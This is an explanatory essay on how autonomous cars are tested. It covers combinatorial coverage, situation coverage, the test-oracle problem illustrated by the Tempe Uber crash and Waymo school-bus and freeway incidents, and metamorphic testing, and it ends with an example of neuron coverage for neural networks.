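A tester first lists the factors and divides each into levels, then rules out impossible combinations and decides how many factors to combine at a time. Software then builds a set of tests in which every permitted combination of that size appears at least once. With three factors at two levels each, four tests cover every pair:

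| Test | Weather | Light | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | day | absent |
| 2 | dry | night | present |
| 3 | rain | day | present |
| 4 | rain | night | absent |

Test 2 combines night with a pedestrian, test 3 combines rain with a pedestrian, and test 4 combines rain with night, but no test has a pedestrian on a rainy night. A car that fails only in that situation would pass all four tests. To be sure of catching the failure, the tester would have to cover triples, which in this small example means running all eight combinations.

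Such a table is called a covering array, and it saves much more work when there are more factors. Ten factors form 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs. If each factor has five levels, each pair of factors has 25 pairs of values, for a total of 1,125. Each test sets all ten factors and covers 45 pairs of values, so at least 1,125 ÷ 45 = 25 tests are needed.

Twenty-five tests are not quite enough. They could cover every pair of values only if no pair appeared twice, and each value would then have to appear in exactly five tests. Each of the ten values in any one test would therefore also appear in four others, making 40 matches spread over only 24 tests. At least one of those 24 would share two values with the first test, which repeats a pair.

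Covering larger combinations quickly becomes more expensive. The table gives the totals for ten factors at five levels. Its last column is only a lower bound, and the number of tests actually needed may be higher:

| What the tests must cover | Combinations to cover | Lower bound on number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 1,125 | 25 |
| Every triple | 15,000 | 125 |
| Every set of four | 131,250 | 625 |
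| Every set of six | 3,281,250 | 15,625 |
| All ten factors together | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, suggest that the number of tests needed in practice may be two to three times the lower bound. For twenty factors with ten values each, one tool covered every pair of values in 180 tests, where the lower bound is 100. Most developers can run a few hundred tests, so the method's value depends on how many factors usually combine to cause a failure.

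### How many factors does a failure need?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began studying this question in 1999. Its researchers examined reports of real software failures and counted how many conditions had to be true at once to trigger each one. Kuhn and colleagues bring together several of the results:

- **Medical devices:** Testing every pair of settings could have detected 97 percent of the flaws behind 109 recalls. The most complex failure needed four conditions.
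- **A web browser and a web server:** One or two conditions triggered more than 70 percent of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.
- **A NASA data system:** The researchers analysed 329 error reports. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, report that a single value triggered 67 percent of the failures, up to two values triggered 93 percent, and up to three triggered 98 percent.

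The way people write conventional software helps to explain this pattern. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei give the example of faulty code that runs only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. A fault that needed eight conditions might lie behind eight such checks, and programmers seldom nest checks that deeply.

The data probably overrepresent simple failures, however. A failure that needs eight conditions is rare and hard to reproduce, so it is less likely to appear in a report with a clear explanation. In the medical study, 233 of the 342 recalls had too little information for the researchers to count the conditions. Kuhn, in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive", but he still expects tests of every four-way to six-way combination to find nearly all faults.

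The 2004 paper also cites a test of an early autonomous system, the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Testing every pair of inputs found over 80 percent of the bugs that affected the planner's ability to find a correct plan, but only about half of those in its engine and interface. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, and driving depends heavily on such sequences.

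NIST nevertheless argues that the findings apply to autonomous vehicles. NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a web page updated in June 2026, recommends testing all five-way to seven-way combinations. It attributes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode to four factors: a truck's white color, its height, its angle, and a brightly lit sky. It also cites a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues, in which tests covering all three-way combinations found all the listed types of fault in automated driving systems. Random testing and search-based testing, which adjusts earlier tests to look for failures, did not find them all in every experiment.

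These results are encouraging for driving systems as a whole but less informative about learned perception. People can name four factors after a crash because they describe the scene in a few words, while a neural network computes its output from every pixel. The same network might detect another white truck at the same angle under an equally bright sky. In the pressure-and-volume example, the faulty code runs whenever both conditions hold, but a test of a neural network can include the right combination of listed values and still not trigger the failure.

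Little direct evidence shows how many factors interact in neural network failures. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that earlier uses of combinatorial testing in deep learning aimed for diverse inputs and did not model how the factors interact. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) describes an experiment on an object-detection network in which tests covering every pair, triple or set of four factor values did not reproduce the developer's quality figures. This is a serious problem for estimating accuracy, but it does not show that the tests were bad at finding faults, which is what covering arrays are for.

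### Coverage measures for driving

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, adapted the idea to the images that developers use to train and test a network. Experts list *n* operating conditions and divide each into classes. The developer chooses a small number *k* and, for every set of *k* conditions, checks which of the possible combinations of classes appear in the images. The share that appears is the *k*-projection coverage.

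For twenty conditions with three classes each, complete coverage would need at least 3²⁰ images, or about 3.5 billion. There are only 1,710 pairs of classes from different conditions, because twenty conditions form 190 pairs and each has nine combinations. The same calculation gives 30,780 triples, although the paper prints 10,260. Experts can also give important classes a higher weight. If rain has a weight of 3 and a cyclist 2, full coverage requires at least six images of a cyclist in rain.

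Cheng and colleagues tried the method on a network that detects the car in front. Their six conditions were the weather, the curve of the road, the number of lanes, the current lane, whether there was a car ahead, and whether there was an oncoming car. They began with five images, and their program proposed six more, which they made in a driving simulator. The eleven images covered every possible pair. The experiment showed that the method can fill gaps automatically, but did not measure whether filling them exposed more of the network's mistakes.

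In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) propose a measure of the same name that counts the situations a robot meets. They imagine a courier robot that leaves the road to avoid a pile-up and tries to stop on what it takes to be grass. The grass is covered in snow, and the robot slides towards a group of children. If nobody had thought of snow, neither the robot's code nor its specification would deal with it, so tests could reach every line of code and every requirement without exposing the problem.

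Alexander and colleagues give a small example in which roads can leave a junction only to the north, south, east or west. Each direction either has a road or does not, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 junction shapes, excluding the case with no roads. They require the vehicle to interact with a car, a bicycle, a heavy lorry and a pedestrian at each junction shape, which gives 15 × 4 = 60 combinations to cover.

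A test in one of those boxes might reveal that a vehicle makes no allowance for how far a lorry's rear wheels swing out in a turn, but the fault might appear only if both vehicles approach from particular directions at particular moments. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that tests could fill all sixty boxes without producing that encounter. Counting a box as covered therefore relies on what they call a uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that the robot will behave similarly, or at least fail similarly, in every situation in the box.

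### Does situation coverage find more faults?

Hawkins and Alexander tested the idea on a simple simulated car that had to find a target on a road network without crashing, leaving the road or crossing into the wrong lane. They described each map by three distances: from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the last junction to the target. They divided each distance into six levels, which made 216 cells.

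They then planted seven faults in the car's software, such as halving the distance at which it could detect road markings. The coverage-guided method generated 20,000 random maps but ran only those that filled an empty cell. A random method, given the same computing time, ran every map it generated. The researchers ran each selected map seven times, once with each fault, and repeated the whole comparison five times.

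| Result | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | about 80% | 36% |
| Planted faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | about 27% | about 20% |
| Average faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |

The coverage-guided method more than doubled the coverage but was only slightly better at finding faults. In further trials at different levels of coverage, those differences explained only about 17 percent of the variation in how many runs revealed a fault. Hawkins and Alexander concluded that situation coverage probably has no significant benefit over random testing for simple software of this kind.

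This is only weak evidence against situation coverage in general. The researchers had chosen faults that were easy to trigger, and once both methods had found all seven, neither could do better. Even without planted faults, the car had at least one accident in about a third of the runs, so some of the apparent detections were probably accidents with other causes. Hawkins and Alexander expect a clearer benefit in more mature software with faults that are harder to find, but their experiment could not test this.

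The choice of cells may also have mattered. All three measures were distances, and none recorded how other drivers behaved. Two of the planted faults appeared only when the car overtook something, and none of the cells required it to overtake.

### Covering behaviour and recorded traffic

*Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) examines what other road users do during a test. The simulation had a driverless car on a straight 99-metre road with one to five pedestrians. Each of the six types of pedestrian followed different rules. Some acted at random, some crossed when the car came close, and some used learning or prediction to choose when to cross. Franco-Vivo called a test interesting if a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision.

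Random pedestrians had by far the highest coverage of possible actions because their movements varied so much. But with one pedestrian in the simulation, only 3.8 percent of their tests were interesting, compared with 16 percent for pedestrians that had learned when to cross. With five pedestrians, the figures were 22.8 and 40.2 percent. Each test ended as soon as it became interesting, so a pedestrian that challenged the car quickly had less time to add new situations to its coverage score. Franco-Vivo did not assess whether the car passed, so the study compares ways of producing difficult encounters but does not show how many faults each would find.

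Developers also build databases of scenarios from recorded traffic. They can measure a database's coverage by listing types of scenario, such as a car cutting in from the left, and counting how many have at least one example. They can also calculate how much of the recorded driving fits any type on the list. If a database has examples of all 40 listed types, but those types describe only 92 of the 100 recorded hours, the first score is 100 percent and the second is 92 percent. Engineers can watch the other eight hours to look for types missing from the list, but they can find only those that occurred during the recording, and estimating what remains unseen takes other methods.

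### How often does each situation occur?

None of these measures requires common situations to appear in the tests as often as they do in real life. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that this makes the results misleading for learned systems, which always make some mistakes. In a hypothetical example, a network correctly identifies 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. Testing it on 900 cats and 100 dogs gives 94 percent accuracy, and swapping those numbers gives 86 percent. With the real ratio in Germany, which Wiesbrock puts at about four cats to three dogs, accuracy is 90.7 percent.

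A covering array can have the same problem, because it includes rare combinations far more often than they occur. Wiesbrock proposes adding probabilities to the description of the operational design domain (ODD). For an automated train, an engineer might specify how often it rains and how rain affects the number of people near the track. Software calculates the probability of each combination, and testers draw their cases in those proportions. They can also reweight existing results to match these probabilities.

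Testers can also use the model to calculate how many cases they need. To estimate a failure rate of about *p* to within *d* at 95 percent confidence, they need roughly (1.96/*d*)² × *p* random cases. If the system fails about once in 1,000 cases and they want to know the rate to within 0.0005, they need about 15,400 cases. The formula does not depend on the number of possible combinations, so random testing can give a useful estimate of the overall failure rate even when the space is enormous.

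That figure is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. Sparrow and colleagues had already objected that statistical sampling will not work for autonomous systems, because the relevant probabilities are likely to be unknown. Wiesbrock replies that even a rough model is better than none. His argument is more convincing for a railway, where operators can count trains, signals and rainy days, than for a battlefield, where an adversary may deliberately create the conditions the system handles worst.

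An overall failure rate can also hide a dangerous group of cases. Wiesbrock describes a system that may miss at most one in 100 million people on the tracks. If it misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million, its average in an evenly mixed population is close enough to the limit that he counts it as a pass. Yet it misses dark-skinned people at twice the allowed rate, so he recommends testing each group separately. Testers can use representative sampling to estimate how often a system fails overall, but they still need to seek out rare combinations to learn where it fails.

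### The denominator problem

Every coverage percentage has a denominator that somebody chose. It includes only the factors on the tester's list, at the level of detail the tester selected. The junction example shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer runs 15 tests on dry roads, one at each junction shape, with one type of road user in each test. All four types appear at both small junctions, with one or two roads, and large ones, with three or four. The same 15 tests can have any of these scores:

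| What counts as a box | Boxes | Filled | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each junction shape and each road user, counted separately | 15 + 4 = 19 | 19 | 100% |
| Each road user at small and large junctions | 2 × 4 = 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Each road user at each junction shape | 15 × 4 = 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Each road user at each shape on dry, wet and snowy roads | 15 × 4 × 3 = 180 | 15 | 8% |

None of the scores is wrong, but a reader who sees only "100 percent" cannot tell which kind of coverage the developer measured. A coverage score for the images used by Cheng and colleagues would be ambiguous in the same way. Their six conditions allow 72 complete combinations, so the eleven images that cover 100 percent of the pairs cover at most 15 percent of the combinations.

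Test sets that cover "all pairs" can differ greatly in size. *M³-Test* (2026), which deals with models that answer questions about pictures, explains that the guarantee depends on how testers separate the factors. Suppose they can alter the picture in four ways and the question in four ways, each at five strengths. If they treat the 20 altered pictures as one factor and the 20 altered questions as another, covering all pairs takes 400 tests. If they split each of these into two factors, the kind of alteration and its strength, the minimum falls to 25.

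DoD warns that coverage becomes harder to achieve when testers define input variables at too high or too low a level. If "rain" is a single category, a system that passes in drizzle also counts as tested in a cloudburst, but if every millimetre of rain is its own category, there are too many to test. How finely to divide a variable depends on the system, because a category is useful only if the system performs about equally well throughout it. Wiesbrock suggests dividing classes until all the cases in each are likely to have the same failure rate, although he admits that developers can hardly do this systematically.

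Testers can check a box by running several different cases in it, and Alexander and colleagues suggest perhaps ten. If some pass and others fail, the box probably needs dividing. But these runs cannot reveal a factor that is missing from the list. For example, a developer might have listed "truck ahead" and "daylight" but not the truck's colour or angle. A test with a dark truck driving straight ahead would then have filled the box, and the coverage report would not have shown that a white truck crossing the road under a bright sky was untested. A regulator who demands full coverage of the ODD faces the same difficulty unless the rules also say what to count.

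## Who decides what correct behaviour is in each test?

Covering a situation only means putting the car in it, so a regulator could settle exactly what to count and still learn little from the coverage score. A person or program, called the test oracle, also has to judge whether the car behaved correctly. The score is the same even if the oracle is missing or mistaken. Mistaken oracles were the main reason the tests that Hamidi and colleagues studied missed most of the faults they triggered.

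Software engineers call the difficulty of telling whether a system behaved correctly in a test the oracle problem. It is mild when a specification defines the correct behaviour, but much worse when the system makes decisions that the specification used to leave to a driver.

### A stopping distance and a crash scene

Suppose a car must stop within 70 metres from 100 km/h on a dry, level road. Engineers bring the car up to speed, brake and measure the stopping distance. Two laboratories with good instruments would agree on whether the car passed, and neither would have to consider why the driver was braking.

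US law pushes car safety rules towards this form. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, must write standards that meet what it calls the "strict objectivity requirements" of the Vehicle Safety Act. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* announced that work had begun on the first standards for automated driving performance that could meet those requirements. Jonathan Morrison, who runs the agency, said in an interview for Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that the aim is for a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies.

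Correct behaviour is hard to define for a requirement such as "drive safely past a crash scene". Someone must decide whether the car may cross a solid centre line to get around the wreck, how close it may pass to a person kneeling beside an open door, and whether waiting behind a fire engine for ten minutes counts as caution or obstruction. Conventional carmakers could leave these decisions to the driver. A test that checked only for collisions would pass a car that parked across an ambulance's path.

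Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, list situations that drivers handle routinely but that will be hard for machines, including police instructions, poorly marked diversions and crashes that the emergency services have not yet reached. Engineers can imagine many such conditions but lack a language precise enough to describe them. Even when they can, they may not know what the system should do. Harel and colleagues also give the example of a cleaning robot. Its specification could list the movements to make, the kinds of dirt to remove, or how the floor should look afterwards. The developers would still have to decide whether the robot should unplug devices that are in the way and how it should handle the risk of breaking something.

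Harel and colleagues also argue that many of these difficulties would remain even if researchers solved every open problem in machine learning or programmers wrote all the rules by hand. The oracle problem therefore adds to the difficulties with learned components.

When a driverless car does something wrong on the road, its tests may not have included that situation. Alternatively, nobody may have decided what the car should do there, or a tester or a program may have accepted behaviour that broke a requirement. Running more scenarios helps only with the first problem.

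### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV under the control of Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The street lights were on, the road was dry and the speed limit was 45 mph. The NTSB reconstructed what the system made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
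| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | not moving |
| 4.2 | vehicle | not moving |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | not moving |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | not moving, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane |

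The system detected her in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time the classification changed, the system dropped the past positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily towards its lane. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

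Correct classification might not have been enough either. The system assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. It could still predict a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only while it continuously detected them and classified them as a pedestrian.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, as designed, waited one second before braking. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, and it relied on the safety driver, who was looking down, to intervene. After that second, braking within the permitted limits could no longer prevent the collision. The design did not allow maximum braking merely to make a crash less severe, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the SUV gradually. The SUV was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian.

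The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. A tester who compared the SUV's emergency response with its design would have found that they matched. Aviation engineers avoid a similar problem by refusing to write tests from the code. In Tempe, the system mainly lacked a requirement to anticipate people crossing anywhere and to brake hard even when it could not avoid hitting them. A scenario with a person pushing a bicycle across the middle of a block could have exposed the problem if testers had judged the result against something other than the design.

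Pedestrians were not unusual there. A one-day count that June found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along the same stretch of road, although a nearby musical event probably raised the numbers. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassification and to use the maximum permitted braking to reduce the severity of a crash. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). That suggests the sensors had supplied enough information, but Uber was assessing its own software on a crash for which the right answer was already known.

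### Stopped school buses

When US school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm for children getting on or off, the law requires other drivers to stop and stay stopped. Because the law defines the correct behaviour, the record with school buses of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is more puzzling than the Tempe crash.

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped bus, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation, and Waymo updated its software on 17 November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now handled such situations better than human drivers. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month, all after Waymo said it had made the update.

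Waymo then filed a formal recall. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus, then moved off before its lights had gone out or its arm had folded back. An oracle that records a pass as soon as the car stops would miss this defect. The tester has to keep watching until the bus is ready to leave.

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Waymo then tested its software with real buses in Austin that December. By late January the district had counted 24 violations. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one from 12 January. The empty car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant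 answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

In this case, the scenario was familiar, the requirement was clear, and the car did the right thing at first, but a human assistant then gave it the wrong answer. An engineer who tested only the driving software, with a simulated assistant that always answered correctly, would have missed the problem.

Waymo may also have misjudged its own repair. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the work was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The regulator has not yet established the causes, and some incidents may have involved scenarios that Waymo's tests missed, such as an unusual angle of approach. Waymo says it has received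 no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the repair worked, since schools close for the summer and a citation depends on someone noticing the violation.

Even the count of violations is hard to judge without the number of encounters. Twenty-four failures in 100 encounters with stopped school buses would be far worse than 24 in 100,000. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA therefore asked how many times each Waymo car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also had to ask for the requirement itself, namely the criteria that the software or a remote assistant uses to decide that a car may proceed.

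### Closed freeways and emergency scenes

Waymo had a similar experience with roadworks. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 to improve how its cars respond to construction zones. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, and resumed freeway service later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California.

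Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV said the incursion had happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing.

Again, the general scenario was on the list, and no one disputes that cars must stay out of a closed work zone. But closures vary in their cones, signs, lighting and parked machinery, so passing in some may reveal little about the next one. The tests probably lacked particular closure scenarios. Waymo's reply also suggests a disagreement about the verdict. If the oracle is "no collision", all three cars passed, but the DMV counted entering the zone as the failure because workers were there.

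A different incident, on 6 November, looks more like a missing requirement. Highway patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, driving slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them, when a Waymo car tried to pass. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. A rule to overtake slow vehicles when the next lane is free would favour passing. The developer needs a further rule, with priority over that one, requiring the car to recognise a traffic break and stay behind the officers.

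Emergency scenes raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. NHTSA (2026) told developers in a letter of 8 July that driverless vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". In the car industry, that term covers problems with either the specification or the system's performance, and the letter does not distinguish between them. It also names no companies or incidents, as Carrier Management (2026) noted, so outsiders cannot work out which kind of problem each case involved.

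NHTSA demands that the vehicles support first responders and "get out of the way". This is reasonable, but testers cannot yet apply it because it doesn't specify which way a car should move if a fire engine approaches from behind and there is a hose across the road ahead, or how many seconds the car may take. Scenarios alone will not help much until someone answers these questions. For now, each developer has to write its own answers, and a fire chief may later tell it that they were wrong.

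### Safety invariants

Koopman and Wagner recommend separating safety requirements from performance goals. Performance goals, such as driving smoothly and arriving promptly, often have no single right answer. A safety invariant is a condition that must hold at every moment, regardless of the car's other goals. Testers can check an invariant without knowing the ideal way to drive through the scene.

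For example, an invariant might require the car always to be able to stop before the nearest obstacle in its path. If *v* is its speed, *t* its reaction time, *a* its braking deceleration and *d* the distance to the obstacle, the condition is:

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*

At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 + 28.6 = 38.6 metres to stop. A program can check many times a second whether the car has that much room, in thousands of randomly generated scenarios, none of which needs its own expected answer.

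A list in NHTSA's request to Waymo would serve as an invariant for school buses: the vehicle never passes a bus that is preparing to load or unload, is doing so or is just finishing, or any bus with its stop arm out. Anyone with video from the bus can check the stop-arm condition.

But the result is reliable only if *d* is measured accurately. In Tempe, the system's records showed no obstacle in the SUV's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. A checker that relied on those records would have reported no violation while the woman was walking towards the lane. Testers need an independent record of where people are, which is easy to get in a simulator but hard to get on a public street.

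Invariants can also conflict. According to its recall report, Waymo designed its system with features to avoid impeding priority vehicles. If an ambulance comes up behind a car that is waiting for a school bus, the car may be unable to satisfy both "never move while the stop arm is out" and "always clear the way for an ambulance", so somebody has to rank them. Testers also have to judge performance, including how much delay is acceptable, because a car that never leaves the depot satisfies nearly every invariant.

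### Metamorphic testing

Sometimes testers do not know the correct output but do know how two outputs should be related. Metamorphic testing checks that relation. For example, someone testing a program that calculates sines may not know the sine of 1.2 radians, but sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*) for every *x*, so the program should give the same result for 1.2 and π − 1.2, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, at least one result is wrong.

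For a driverless car, the tester might simulate a person crossing the road at a crosswalk, then repeat the scene without the painted lines. The tester doesn't have to specify the perfect braking curve, only a relation between the two runs, such as that the car must leave the person at least as much room the second time, give or take half a metre. Uber's design treated pedestrians differently near a crosswalk, and this pair of tests might have revealed that. Another pair could show the same person with and without a bicycle.

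Choosing a relation takes judgement, because many changes to a scene should affect how the car drives. For example, it should drive more slowly in heavy rain, and perhaps a little more slowly near a crosswalk even when nobody is crossing. Testers will waste time on harmless differences if the relation is too strict and miss important ones if it is too loose. In closed-loop tests, the two runs may also diverge for harmless reasons.

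A more basic weakness is that a consistently wrong system can pass. A program that returns zero for every input passes the sine test. A car that drives into a closed work zone both by day and by night satisfies the relation that lighting should make no difference. Metamorphic testing is good at finding inconsistencies that no one thought to forbid, but it cannot supply a missing rule about police traffic breaks.

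### Comparison with a competent driver

Testers can also compare the car with a model of a competent human driver, usually a few equations for reaction time, braking and perhaps steering. The car fails if it has a collision that the model would have avoided. If the model would also have crashed, the tester may accept that the collision was unavoidable. This comparison is useful when requiring "no collision" would be too strict, such as when another driver swerves into the car from a metre away.

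The Tempe crash shows why the method is appealing and how much its results depend on its assumptions. The SUV was about 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before it hit the woman, and was travelling at about 20 metres per second. If the model driver notices her at that moment, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car travels 30 metres during the reaction and 29 while braking. It stops about 15 metres before the point of impact, so the Uber system clearly fails by this standard.

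Now suppose the model driver notices her 2.6 seconds before impact, when the system first classified her as a bicycle. Only about 48 metres remain, and the model car reaches the point of impact at more than 20 mph, although she might have walked clear by then. The verdict depends on when a competent driver would have noticed a person crossing at night. The braking equations do not provide that time, so testers would have to measure it with real drivers on a similar road.

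Such models work best for short conflicts in which the main decision is when to brake. No one has an equation for how a competent driver interprets a police officer's gesture or chooses a route through a crash scene.

Human behaviour can also be a poor standard. During the Austin incident in January, five other vehicles passed the same school bus, four of them before the remote assistant had answered. The Waymo car's behaviour would have counted as correct if the standard had been the surrounding traffic. In November 2025, the company could have been right that its cars handled school buses better than human drivers do, and the district right that the cars were still breaking the law. Waymo's good overall crash record doesn't show that its cars pass school buses legally, because a car can pass one illegally without hitting anyone. Before running the test, someone has to choose whether the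 car should match ordinary drivers or do what the law requires.

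## Why do the usual coverage measures fail for learned behaviour?

Even when testers can judge each run, they need to know whether their tests have exercised everything that determines how an autonomous car behaves. For conventional software, code coverage gives a partial answer, because programmers write the behaviour into the code. A neural network's behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training, which code coverage does not measure.

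### Code coverage of a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. Its output goes to neurons in the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the network's outputs mostly match the right answers in the training data.

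The program that does this arithmetic is short and goes through the same steps for every image, so a photograph of an empty car park can execute the same lines as a photograph of a child in the road. This can make code coverage misleading. In most of the systems tested in *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), a single randomly chosen input executed 100 percent of the code but activated fewer than 10 percent of the neurons.

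Code coverage cannot distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. If a developer replaced all the weights with random numbers, the same tests would execute the same lines, although the network would no longer recognise anything. Modified condition/decision coverage adds little, because the network's arithmetic contains hardly any decisions like the one in the thrust-reverser example. These measures are still useful for the ordinary software around the network, such as the code that resizes camera images or reads the wheel sensors.

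### Why a pass says less about similar cases

Three tests were enough to check the altitude rule because the testers knew the program compared altitude with 2,500. A network's answer also changes at certain boundaries, but nobody has written them down, and they depend on far more than one number. Udacity, an online education company, published a set of driving images that researchers often use to test steering networks. Each image has 640 × 480 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 921,600 numbers.

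People cannot tell by looking at images where a network's behaviour will change. Pei and colleagues tested a steering network based on an Nvidia design. It correctly output a left turn for one image but a right turn, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version of it. A tester who had covered the category "left-hand bend, daylight" with the lighter image would have had no reason to try the darker one.

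Researchers can also produce such failures deliberately by calculating which small changes to the pixels would push the network most strongly towards a mistake. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the changes are often too small for people to notice. Unlike changes in brightness, which happen every evening, such precise alterations are unlikely to arise by chance, so adversarial examples do not show that a network will often fail on the road.

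Whole driving systems can be just as sensitive to details that should not matter. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which LMDrive, an AI driving system, had to join a main road. With one car approaching 35 metres away, it merged ahead of that car. When the researchers added another car behind the first, 45 metres away, LMDrive waited for both to pass. The paper also cites earlier work in which driving systems passed a scenario and then failed it after the testers rotated the whole layout on the map, leaving every distance and speed unchanged.

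This is a different problem from non-repeatable behaviour. A network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to exactly the same image, so repeating the test with the lighter image would never reveal the wrong turn that the darker one causes every time. Testers have to vary the image to find it. Repeating a test helps when the result depends on chance, for example through sensor noise or the timing of messages between computers. On a real road the two problems can combine, because when a scene lies close to one of the network's boundaries, tiny differences between camera frames can change the decision, and runs that look identical may end differently.

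Networks with equal test scores can also behave differently in use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called this underspecification, because the training data and the usual tests do not determine which of many possible rules the network learns. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random choices made during training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated ones, so a developer could not have used the ordinary scores to pick the copy that was most accurate on pixelated images.

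Pei and colleagues had already found something similar with three steering networks. All three scored between 99.91 and 99.96 percent on the same driving data, but the researchers could generate images that made them steer differently. More recently, Li and colleagues tested two AI driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser. When joining a main road, the systems misjudged when to pull out at similar rates, in 5.1 and 6.8 percent of tests. In lane-change tests, InterFuser changed lanes but sometimes did so dangerously, while Transfuser never changed lanes. These two systems differ in design as well as training, so they are less closely matched than the 50 copies. In both studies, systems with similar results on one set of tests behaved differently on another.

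### Neuron coverage and surprise

If the behaviour is in the network's numbers, testers could try to measure how much of the network's activity their tests produce. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage for this purpose. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test:

neuron coverage = number of neurons activated by at least one test ÷ total number of neurons

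Suppose a tiny network has four neurons, N1 to N4, and the threshold is 0.5. Three test images give these outputs:

| Test image | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person by day | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 50% |
| Person at night | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 75% |
| Empty road in fog | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 100% |

The car brakes if N1 + N2 − N3 − N4 is greater than zero. In the three tests, this comes to 1.5, 0.4 and −1.1, so the car correctly brakes for both people and drives on in the fog. Neuron coverage is complete, and all the tests pass.

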